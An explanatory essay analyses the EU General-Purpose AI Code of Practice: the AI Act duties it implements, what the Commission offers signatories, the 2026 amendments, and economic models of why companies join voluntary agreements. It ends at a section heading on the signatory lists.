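# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a test of inducements to sign

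## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the choice put to AI companies

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those that run chatbots or write software. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, published it on 10 July 2025 as a companion to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Companies must obey the Act, and following the Code is one way to show that they do. The Commission has promised easier regulatory treatment to companies that sign. Most leading Western developers signed, xAI signed one of the three chapters, and Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

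The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants, and its rules are stricter for more dangerous uses. Chapter V covers the models these products are built on. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Legislators added it after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and settled most of it quickly, late in the negotiations.

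### Which models and which companies

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, an AI model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act treats a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products.

That wording leaves room for dispute, so the European Commission issued guidelines that set a numerical threshold. According to the Commission's summary of them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. The total number of these operations, each a single arithmetic step, is the usual measure of how much computing went into training a model. Training a model with one billion parameters (its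 adjustable numbers) on a large dataset takes about 10^23. The threshold is only a guide, and the rules may exclude a model above it that does one narrow thing or cover a versatile model below it.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, by nearly any means, including a download, a cloud service or an API. A company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which few adaptations do.

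The Act places extra duties on providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do harm across the whole EU market. Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, so a company that trains a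 very capable model with less computation can still face the extra duties.

### What the law requires

Four duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models in general. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's edition, a provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, keep it current, and hand it over if the authorities ask;
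- give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders refuse to let others mine their work;
- publish a reasonably detailed summary of the content used for training.

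A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties. They appear in Article 55, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it (the institute is a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act):

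- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess the systemic risks it may pose in the EU, and reduce them;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. A Commission press release of July 2026 gives a fair idea of the risks the Office has in mind: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

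### Why anyone needed a code

Articles 53 and 55 together fill perhaps two pages. They use phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without specifying what engineers should do in practice. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the arrangement as high-level legal duties that companies may meet by different technical means, with a non-binding code to guide them.

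EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can prove otherwise. But according to the European Commission, the AI standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems, not general-purpose AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code first, which could leave companies without standards until at least 2030. The Act provides for codes of practice as a stopgap "until a harmonised standard is published", which on that schedule would be five years or more.

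The Code of Practice is a weaker instrument than the harmonised standards it stands in for. Only those standards carry a presumption of conformity, and the Code (text hosted by the Future of Life Institute) states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### Who wrote it

The AI Office launched the drafting in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it, most of them from computer science and AI governance, with lawyers in charge of copyright. The more than 1,400 participants came from industry, academia, civil society, rights holders and national governments. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text.

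Model providers had better access than anyone else, including their own workshops with the experts, but they did not write the code. Companies or their associations usually write the codes of conduct that go with other EU digital laws. Here a company could object to a measure and still find it in the final text, and in July 2025 it was given a finished document to accept or decline.

The companies also knew what might happen if the drafting failed. Article 56, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, a deadline the experts missed by more than two months. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules binding on all providers. Providers therefore had a reason to want a code to exist, but any single provider had much less reason to sign, since it could rely on the others to make the Code succeed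 and then stay out.

### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter puts the two documentation duties into a standard Model Documentation Form. A signatory records the model's architecture, training data, energy use and other details on the form and keeps it for at least ten years. Companies that build on the model can request the information meant for them and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

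The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Signatories commit to collect only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, which rules out getting around paywalls, and to obey machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit. They also commit to make infringing output less likely and to give rights holders a way to complain.

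The Safety and Security chapter is far longer than the others and applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a framework that defines in advance the levels of risk it will accept, tests each model against it, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, gives independent outside evaluators free access, and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which can be as short as two days when critical infrastructure is affected.

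The Code of Practice has no chapter on the summary of training content, for which the AI Office drew up a separate template. Every provider must use that template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

### The timetable

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, publish their findings that the Code is adequate |
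| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers of enforcement begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

Companies had three weeks to read the final Code before the duties took effect. For the first year, the duties were law but the Commission could not punish breaches. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest providers, 3% of turnover amounts to billions.

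In 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay the rules on general-purpose models. Enforcement against model providers began on schedule, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers still have extra time to bring older models into compliance, but developers replace their models so quickly that this probably covers fewer of the models in use each month.

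### The choice

The word "voluntary" is slightly misleading, because a company that declines to sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that signs, faces the same maximum fine, and answers to the same office. Signing determines how the company shows that it complies with those duties. A company can avoid them only by keeping its model off the EU market.

The Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply: a code of practice, a harmonised standard, or what it calls "alternative adequate means". No harmonised standard exists, so only the other two are available. A signatory can point to the Code and to its own record of following it. A provider that has not signed must work out its own measures and explain to the Commission why they are adequate, and the Commission judges the explanation. A company can also sign only some chapters, in which case it needs alternative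 adequate means for whatever the other chapters cover.

The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is correct as a matter of law. Signing nevertheless commits a company to details that the Act leaves out. Article 53 has no 14-day deadline or ten-year archive, and Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators. The AI Office can check these precise commitments more easily than the Act's vague duties. A company that does not sign remains free to argue that other measures satisfy the Act, but it may lose that argument.

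To encourage companies to sign, the Commission offers them lighter and more predictable treatment, as regulators in many other fields have done. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's main page on the subject, describes this as less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. The Code is a good test of whether easier treatment by the regulator persuades companies to join a voluntary scheme. In most such schemes, a company that stays out avoids the commitments altogether, so it is hard to separate its view of the inducement from its view of the commitments. Here the underlying duties are the same whether or not a company signs, and more of the difference lies in how the regulator treats it. The separation isn't perfect, because the Code's details impose burdens of their own and signing also sends a message to customers and politicians.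 Still, about two dozen companies signed, and a few very large ones refused the same offer.

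## What the Commission promises those who sign

The Commission's offer to signatories is spread across several sources. Two parts are in the AI Act, which binds the Commission. Most of the rest is in section 5 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025), and one part appears only on its website. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, explain how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it. The Commission may amend or withdraw them. The web pages carry even less weight because they only answer common questions.

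| What a signatory gets | Where it appears | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The right to rely on the Code to show compliance | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act | Binding law |
| Consideration of its commitments when the Commission sets a fine | Article 101 of the Act | Binding law, but the Commission decides how much they count |
| Enforcement that focuses on adherence to the Code | Guidelines, paragraph 94 | Stated policy |
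| "Increased trust" | Guidelines, paragraph 94 | Stated policy, with no definition |
| Good-faith treatment in the first year | Two web pages, in different words | Informal statement |

### Relying on the Code

Under Article 53(4) of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their duties. Article 55(2) gives providers of systemic-risk models the same right for their extra duties. A provider that takes this route has to show that it does what the Code describes. It does not have to design its own method of compliance and persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough, because the Commission and the AI Board have already found the Code adequate.

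A signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance only if it follows the Code, and only for the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). It must still notify the Commission when it trains a systemic-risk model and appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU.

Signing also does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's safety testing, the company can offer its adherence to the Code only as evidence, which the Office may find insufficient. For a company that follows the Code exactly, the difference is probably small, because the Commission would struggle to explain in court why measures it had declared adequate were inadequate. The difference matters more where the Code leaves room for judgment. For example, the Safety and Security chapter lets each company define the levels of risk it will accept, and the Office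 may disagree with the company's choice.

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, which paragraph 100 of the guidelines reserves for harmonised standards. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, wrongly told readers that adherence should bring "a presumption of compliance" with the duties the Code covers. *EU AI Act* (Halford, 2025), a briefing from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, correctly says that it does not, and adds that signing creates no presumption under copyright or data protection law either. A company that keeps every commitment in the Copyright chapter can therefore still lose a lawsuit to a rights holder.

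### Enforcement and trust

The Commission "will focus its enforcement activities" on checking that providers who adhere to the Code continue to do so. In its April 2025 consultation draft, it had written only that signatories could expect this focus (European Commission, 2025). The final wording is a firmer commitment, but it applies to companies that adhere to the Code rather than to all signatories.

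This promise is useful in practice because a company knows which questions to expect. Before opening any general inquiry into whether a signatory's cybersecurity is "adequate", the AI Office should ask whether the company wrote its safety framework, sent its model report and kept its documentation up to date.

The Commission still keeps all its powers over signatories. Companies that build products on a model can also file a complaint against its provider under Article 89(2), whether or not the provider has signed.

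"Increased trust" is the vaguest of the benefits. The Commission's only reason for it is that signatories will be open about the measures they take. It does not explain what the trust consists of, and the promise would be hard to enforce in court. The Commission also promises trust from "other stakeholders", which it has no power to deliver. In practice, increased trust probably means fewer requests for information. The Commission warns non-signatories of extra requests because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply, so a company that the Office understands well should receive fewer. But the guidelines do not limit requests to signatories.

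### Two versions of the first-year promise

For the year before its power to fine began, the Commission promised to be patient with signatories that had not yet put the whole Code into practice. It published two versions of this promise.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, if signatories are behind on their commitments, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In separate answers about how to sign, the Commission wrote that the Office "will not necessarily" consider the commitments broken, and did not mention violations of the Act. In both, the Commission adds that the Office will assume good faith and help signatories catch up.

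The first version is much better for a company because it covers the law as well as the Code and has no exceptions. The second lets the Office decide that a particular signatory has broken its commitments. The second has no end date, but its justification weakens with time, because it rests on the Code having only just come out and on some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, taking a while to put in place.

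Neither version binds the Commission, and neither page indicates which prevails. Halford passed the firmer wording on to clients in August 2025. A lawyer who had read only the page on signing would have advised more caution. The firmer wording was still on the Commission's website after an update on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before its power to fine began.

The discrepancy mattered less than it might seem, because the European Commission could not fine anyone that year. In paragraph 115 of the guidelines, it acknowledged that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" before 2 August 2026, which protected companies that refused to sign as much as those that signed. The promise gave signatories an extra benefit only if a lapse in the first year could count against a company later.

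A lapse in the year before August 2026 could possibly count towards a later fine. The guidelines direct fines at providers "not fully compliant on that date", so a company that had corrected the lapse by then is unlikely to be fined for it. If the lapse continued, the Commission must consider how long it lasted when setting the fine, and might start counting in August 2025, when the duties became law. A signatory, unlike a company that had not signed, could reply that the AI Office had undertaken not to reproach it for that first year.

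Practical help was probably the more useful part of the offer. The AI Office promised to work closely "in particular" with providers that adhere to the Code, so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delay. That is attractive to a company that releases a new model every few months. But the Commission offers much of the same help to everyone in its guidelines. It invites any provider that foresees difficulties to contact the Office, and it promises particular consideration to companies that had not released a systemic-risk model in the EU before August 2025.

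### How signing affects a fine

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the same maximum fine for signatories and non-signatories, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which is harsh for small developers. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined three-quarters of its turnover, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

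Signing can reduce a fine below that ceiling, but the Act and the guidelines differ on how commitments count. Under Article 101, the Commission "shall" take into account commitments a company has made in a code of practice. In paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the Commission wrote that it "may" take implemented commitments into account as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

Guidelines cannot override the Act, so the Commission has to consider the commitments, but it does not have to reduce the fine. Article 101 does not specify that commitments count in the company's favour. If a company knowingly broke a precise promise it had made in the Code, the Commission might cite the promise as evidence that the infringement was intentional. The guidelines do treat commitments as mitigating, but only if the company has carried them out. *European Commission Provides Guidelines for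 Complying With AI Act* (2025), from the trade news site PYMNTS, quoted more generous wording from the Commission, that the AI Office may "favourably take into account" commitments made in the Code. That phrase is not in section 5 of the final guidelines.

Companies that have not signed can earn similar credit another way. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it also considers commitments made under Article 93(3), which lets a provider of a systemic-risk model offer to reduce a risk that the Commission has raised with it. A company that thinks the Commission gave its commitments too little weight can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

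Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. If the Code gives a signatory 14 days to answer a customer and the signatory takes 20, it has missed a commitment but has not necessarily broken the Act. Article 101 has four grounds:

- infringing the Act, intentionally or through negligence;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
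- failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

Two of these concern requests for information or access. The Commission warns companies that don't sign the Code to expect more requests of both kinds, which would give them more chances to respond late or badly.

### What a company takes on by not signing

The Act itself imposes only one of the burdens on non-signatories. A provider that does not adhere to a code or follow a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Under the guidelines, the company will have to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. For as long as its models are in use, it may also receive more requests for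 information and for access to evaluate them.

The gap analysis is only a suggestion, but it is hard to think of a simpler way for a company that hasn't signed to show that it complies. The company would go through the Code measure by measure, explain what it does instead, and argue that the substitute meets the same legal duty. Even companies that rejected the Code would therefore be measured against it, and they would have to do some of the work they avoided by not signing, in the form of paperwork. They could still use other methods, and change those methods later without breaking a commitment.

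Providers must send these reports to the Commission through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as reports on how providers that have not signed "intend to comply with the AI Act". Section 5 of the guidelines sets no deadline or format for the reports. Signatories with systemic-risk models use the same platform to submit their safety frameworks and model reports.

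Signatories also have paperwork, and how much work a company saves by signing depends on its models. A signatory that provides an ordinary general-purpose model fills in the documentation form and keeps it until somebody asks for it, which is less work than writing and filing the report required of a non-signatory. A provider of systemic-risk models has a lot to file either way, because a signatory must give the Office a framework and a report on each model, and the Commission expects "proactive reporting" from non-signatories as well. Signing mostly saves such a company the effort of defending its choice of method.

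Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign the code "may" receive more requests from the Office. Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues (2025) overstated this in *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, when they wrote that staying out "will result in" more requests. Some increase is likely, because the Office will "typically need more detailed information" from non-signatories, according to the guidelines, including information about changes to their models. But the Commission's reason is that it would know too little about how these companies comply, and a company with a thorough report could argue that it had already dealt with that problem.

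### What the 2026 amendment changed

As originally passed, Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a binding measure the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. Approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union". The guidelines repeat this phrase without explaining what it would mean for a company that had not signed. Approval might have brought the Code closer to a rule for everyone.

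The AI Omnibus removed this power in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that formal approval is not strictly necessary, because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signatories lost the chance that the Code would gain a firmer status, and the Commission can no longer extend it to other companies by this route. The guidelines of July 2025 still describe the old power.

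The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows a second change to Article 56. Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. Now the Commission assesses this, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so in practice the member states, which the Board represents, go from joint assessors to advisers.

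The amendment removed the formal approval procedure, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved code of practice". Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, evidently in error for Article 55(2).) Article 56 still allows the Commission to impose common rules if a code turns out to be inadequate. The Omnibus did not change the right to rely on the Code or the rules on fines, so a company gains the same from signing today as it did in 2025.

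### Signing in part, and leaving

A company can sign only some of the Code's chapters. Under paragraph 94 of the guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the Code to show compliance "in that respect", but it can still do so for the chapters it has signed. The European Commission applied this rule to xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright through alternative adequate means.

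The Act itself mentions only a narrower kind of partial adherence. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means leaving out the Safety and Security chapter. The freedom to leave out any other chapter comes from the guidelines. PYMNTS reported that AI developers had been asking to choose which chapters to sign, and that many in the creative industries feared companies would use this option to avoid the Copyright chapter. Providers without systemic-risk models may also sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily, if they specify which of their models it will cover.

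To join the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. The Commission asked existing providers to do this before 1 August 2025, but it accepts signatures at any time, so a company can wait to see how the Office treats others. The Commission lists signatories publicly only if they agree, so a company missing from the list may conceivably have signed.

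The European Commission says in its answers on signing that a signatory may withdraw "at any time", and it mentions no notice period or penalty. A company that withdraws must then show that it complies with the AI Act through alternative adequate means. Signing also does not commit a company to later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign again if it changes.

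## When such a promise is enough to make a company join

A company that accepts the Commission's promise has to keep the Code's commitments in return. Economists have worked out when companies and countries accept bargains like this, mostly by studying pollution. Their models suggest which AI companies are likely to sign.

### Agreements with no enforcer

No court or police force can make a country join a treaty or stay in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much an environmental treaty can achieve without such enforcement. Such a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

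*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 10 to each of the ten, and costs the country that cuts it a little more than the previous unit. A country's net benefit is 10*Q* − 0.125*q*², where *Q* is the total cut and *q* is its own. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because beyond that, each unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Countries that sign also count the benefit to their fellow members, so two signatories cut 80 units each and three cut 120 each.

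| Number of signatories | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Once two countries have joined, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. All ten countries would be far better off if everyone signed, but any one of them could then get 32,600 by leaving, because it would benefit from the other nine countries' cuts while making only a small one itself.

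Other versions of the model allow large treaties, but only when cooperation adds little. Barrett concludes in the FAO report that treaties with many members are "unlikely to demand that signatories do much more" than they would have done anyway. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) found the same pattern across the research on climate agreements, where coalitions "tend to be either small or shallow".

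Barrett argues in the report's last chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is probably not a counterexample, despite its many members and strict limits. A 1988 US government study estimated that making the required cuts alone would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, so the country had good reason to make them with or without a treaty. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement changed anyone's behaviour, and this applies to the Code too.

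Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that loose agreements can attract many members and leave countries better off than tight ones, although they don't last as long.

### Benefits reserved for members

Countries benefit from free-riding in Barrett's example because those outside the treaty get the cleaner air too. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, discuss remedying this by tying the treaty to something outsiders don't get, such as joint research on new technology. A country that leaves then loses the research, so it stays if the research is worth more than the saving from free-riding.

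Penalties on outsiders work the same way. In Nordhaus's simulations, a fairly low tariff on imports from non-members was enough to hold a large climate coalition together, as long as its carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that such threats are hard to make credible because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

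The Commission uses both methods when it offers signatories simpler compliance and warns other companies to expect more questions. Its threat is more credible than the threat of a tariff, because the AI Office needs only staff time to question a company. But staff time is limited, and a company may doubt that the Office has enough.

### Signing under threat of regulation

Companies, unlike countries, have a government above them that can impose rules if they don't volunteer. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, set out when a food producer will adopt safety measures on its own initiative. It volunteers if

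*B*ᵥ + *S* − *C*ᵥ − *qL* ≥ *r*(*B*ₘ − *C*ₘ − *qL*) + (1 − *r*)(*B*₀ − *pL*).

The left side is the company's expected payoff if it volunteers. This is revenue and goodwill (*B*ᵥ) plus any subsidy (*S*), minus the cost of the measures (*C*ᵥ) and the expected loss from contamination, which costs *L* and happens with probability *q*. The right side is its expected payoff if it waits. With probability *r*, the regulator imposes the same measures, with benefit *B*ₘ and cost *C*ₘ. Otherwise the company does nothing, earns *B*₀, and runs a higher risk of contamination, *p*.

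If regulation is certain, *r* is 1 and the condition simplifies to *B*ᵥ + *S* − *C*ᵥ ≥ *B*ₘ − *C*ₘ. Segerson concludes that the company will then always volunteer, even without a subsidy, because volunteering earns at least as much goodwill and costs no more.

The AI Act looks like this case, since its duties apply to every provider. If Segerson's result carried over, every provider would have signed the Code, but some refused. The most likely explanation is her assumption that a volunteer can choose the cheapest way to reach the target, while a regulator may dictate the method. The Code is closer to the reverse, because the Act sets broad duties and the Code contains the detailed instructions. A company that wants flexibility may have more of it if it doesn't sign.

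Regulation also has to be certain in practice, because a company that thinks the AI Office will rarely enforce the law will behave as if *r* were well below 1. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that companies generally agree to do more when legislation is more likely to follow a refusal, but that free-riding can prevent an agreement when several companies face the threat together.

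Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example of two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. Under the tax, each would earn $64. If both cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If one cuts to 6 and the other does nothing, they also meet the target, but the firm that cut earns $84 while the other earns $100. One firm will probably volunteer, since $84 is more than $64, and the other will probably not cut at all.

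AI companies faced the same temptation while the Code was being drafted under the threat of common rules. Most of that threat ended in August 2025, after the Code passed its assessment. Since then, a company that doesn't sign has gained little from other companies' signatures.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, ask why a company would pay to join a programme when it could adopt good practices without joining. They answer that a programme works like a club whose members share a good reputation. Customers and regulators can't easily see what happens inside a factory, and membership gives them a reason to trust the company.

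ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Setting up a certified system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Researchers who studied about 3,700 American facilities found that certified ones complied with clean air law better than they would have without certification. Regulators told the researchers that they respected the certificate, but one said very few of his colleagues would give a certified facility "an auto pass".

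AI developers have a similar problem, because a business that buys access to a model can't check how carefully the developer tested it. A signature on the Code might reassure the buyer. As Potoski and Prakash note, a club that everyone has joined no longer distinguishes its members. But as the list of signatories grows, a large company's absence becomes more noticeable, so concern for their reputation can still lead the last few companies to sign.

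Governments can also offer club members lighter regulation, which private clubs cannot. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, explain why governments tend to offer little of it. An agency takes a political risk when it rewards companies it is supposed to police, so it attaches strict entry requirements to generous rewards, and few companies join. Among the American programmes they examined, those with the most regulatory relief had the fewest members. On their reasoning, a code as easy to join as this one should offer a modest reward, which fits the Commission's vague terms.

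### The joining condition

These accounts can be combined into one condition for the Code. A company signs if

*A* + *F* + *R* > *K*.

- *A* is the saving in compliance cost, mainly from not having to design and defend its own method.
- *F* is the fall in expected fines and in the cost of scrutiny.
- *R* is the gain in reputation.
- *K* is the cost of commitments that the company would not otherwise make.

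*K* excludes anything the company already does or that the Act would require anyway. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and pays outside testers might spend little more to comply with the Safety and Security chapter, while a competitor of the same size that does neither might spend a lot. *K* should also include less obvious costs, such as the risk that rights holders will quote a company's copyright commitments against it in court.

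*F* and *R* can both be negative. A careless signatory might be more likely to get into trouble than a careless outsider, because the Code's promises are so precise. A signature that pleases European customers may also annoy American politicians who dislike EU regulation.

Consider a company as large as Meta, which reported revenue of $164.5 billion for 2024, the last full year before the Code came out. Its maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, would be about $4.9 billion. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that a realistic fine is a tenth of the maximum, about $490 million, and that the company has a 6% chance of being fined over three years if it doesn't sign the Code and a 3% chance if it does. Signing then reduces its expected fines by about $15 million.

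The table adds invented figures for the other terms and shows how the answer changes.

| $ million over three years | Starting case | Enforcement unlikely | Copyright chapter costly | Copyright costly, company signs the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in compliance cost | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Fall in expected fines | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Fall in cost of scrutiny | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gain in reputation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
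| Cost of new commitments | −23 | −23 | −56 | −16 |
| **Net gain from signing** | **+9** | **−8** | **−24** | **+7** |

In the starting case, the company signs. If it thinks fines are a tenth as likely and the AI Office will ask few questions of anyone, it stays out. The table probably makes signing look more attractive than it is in this second case, because a company that expects little enforcement could also file a thin report on its own methods and save most of the compliance cost.

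With these figures, signing pays only if it lowers the chance of a fine by at least 1.2 percentage points. The size of the maximum fine matters much less than whether signing changes the chance of being fined. A cautious company might accept a smaller reduction, because expected values don't account for how much it wants to avoid the risk of a large fine.

The copyright columns cover the case in which obeying the copyright chapter would deprive the company of valuable training data, raising the chapter's cost from $7 million to $40 million. Signing the whole Code is then a bad deal, but signing the other two chapters is still worth $7 million. A company that objects to only one chapter should therefore leave out that chapter and sign the rest. If it rejects the whole Code, it must have another reason: the other chapters also cost it more than they are worth, a partial signature earns it no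 goodwill, or it sees some value in refusing. For example, a very large company might hope that its refusal will help weaken the law, a motive that none of these models includes.

### How the Code differs from a treaty

In Barrett's example, members cut more pollution when another country joins, and what each country gets depends on how many join. The Commission, by contrast, offers the tenth signatory the same treatment as the first. A company can therefore decide largely by what it would itself gain or lose from signing, and nothing in the offer itself keeps membership small. Other companies' choices still matter somewhat, through reputation and because the AI Office has limited staff and can question each non-signatory closely only if there are few of them.

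The other difference is that the law still binds companies that stay out. A country outside a climate treaty can go on polluting, whereas a provider that refuses the Code avoids only the detail the Code adds to the Act. This makes signing less burdensome, but it also reduces the reward, because the Commission can only make compliance easier to prove.

### Who should sign

If Barrett's reasoning applies to the Code, it will attract companies that already do most of what it requires, and they will change little after signing. A signatory that made large and costly changes would be evidence against this account. We should also see signatories leave, or decline to sign again, if a revised Code requires much more.

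If the threat account is right, the companies that sign should be those that do a lot of business in Europe and expect the AI Office to use its powers. Companies that sell little in the EU, or believe that political pressure will keep enforcement weak, should stay out. A company that refused in 2025 should have reconsidered as the start of fines in August 2026 approached. If nobody changed their mind, either the threat was weak or something else was driving the decision. The hardest case for this account to explain would be a company with large European revenues that kept refusing.

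Under the club account, a company's decision to sign depends on whom it needs to impress. A developer that sells to banks, hospitals and governments has more use for a certificate of good conduct than one that gives its models away or makes its money from advertising. The account also implies that companies that sign for this reason will publicize that they have signed.

A cautious developer with many European business customers is likely to sign whichever of these accounts is right, so its signature does little to help us choose between them. Refusals and partial signatures are more informative, especially from companies that resemble signatories in size and European sales.

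## The companies that signed the whole Code, and those that stayed away

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties took effect, the European Commission published its first list of signatories. It named 26 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The total, which Kroet led with in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, is a poor guide to how well the offer worked, because Google counted as one signatory and so did several obscure firms that may never have trained a model. By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21, but no large company had left.

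### The two lists

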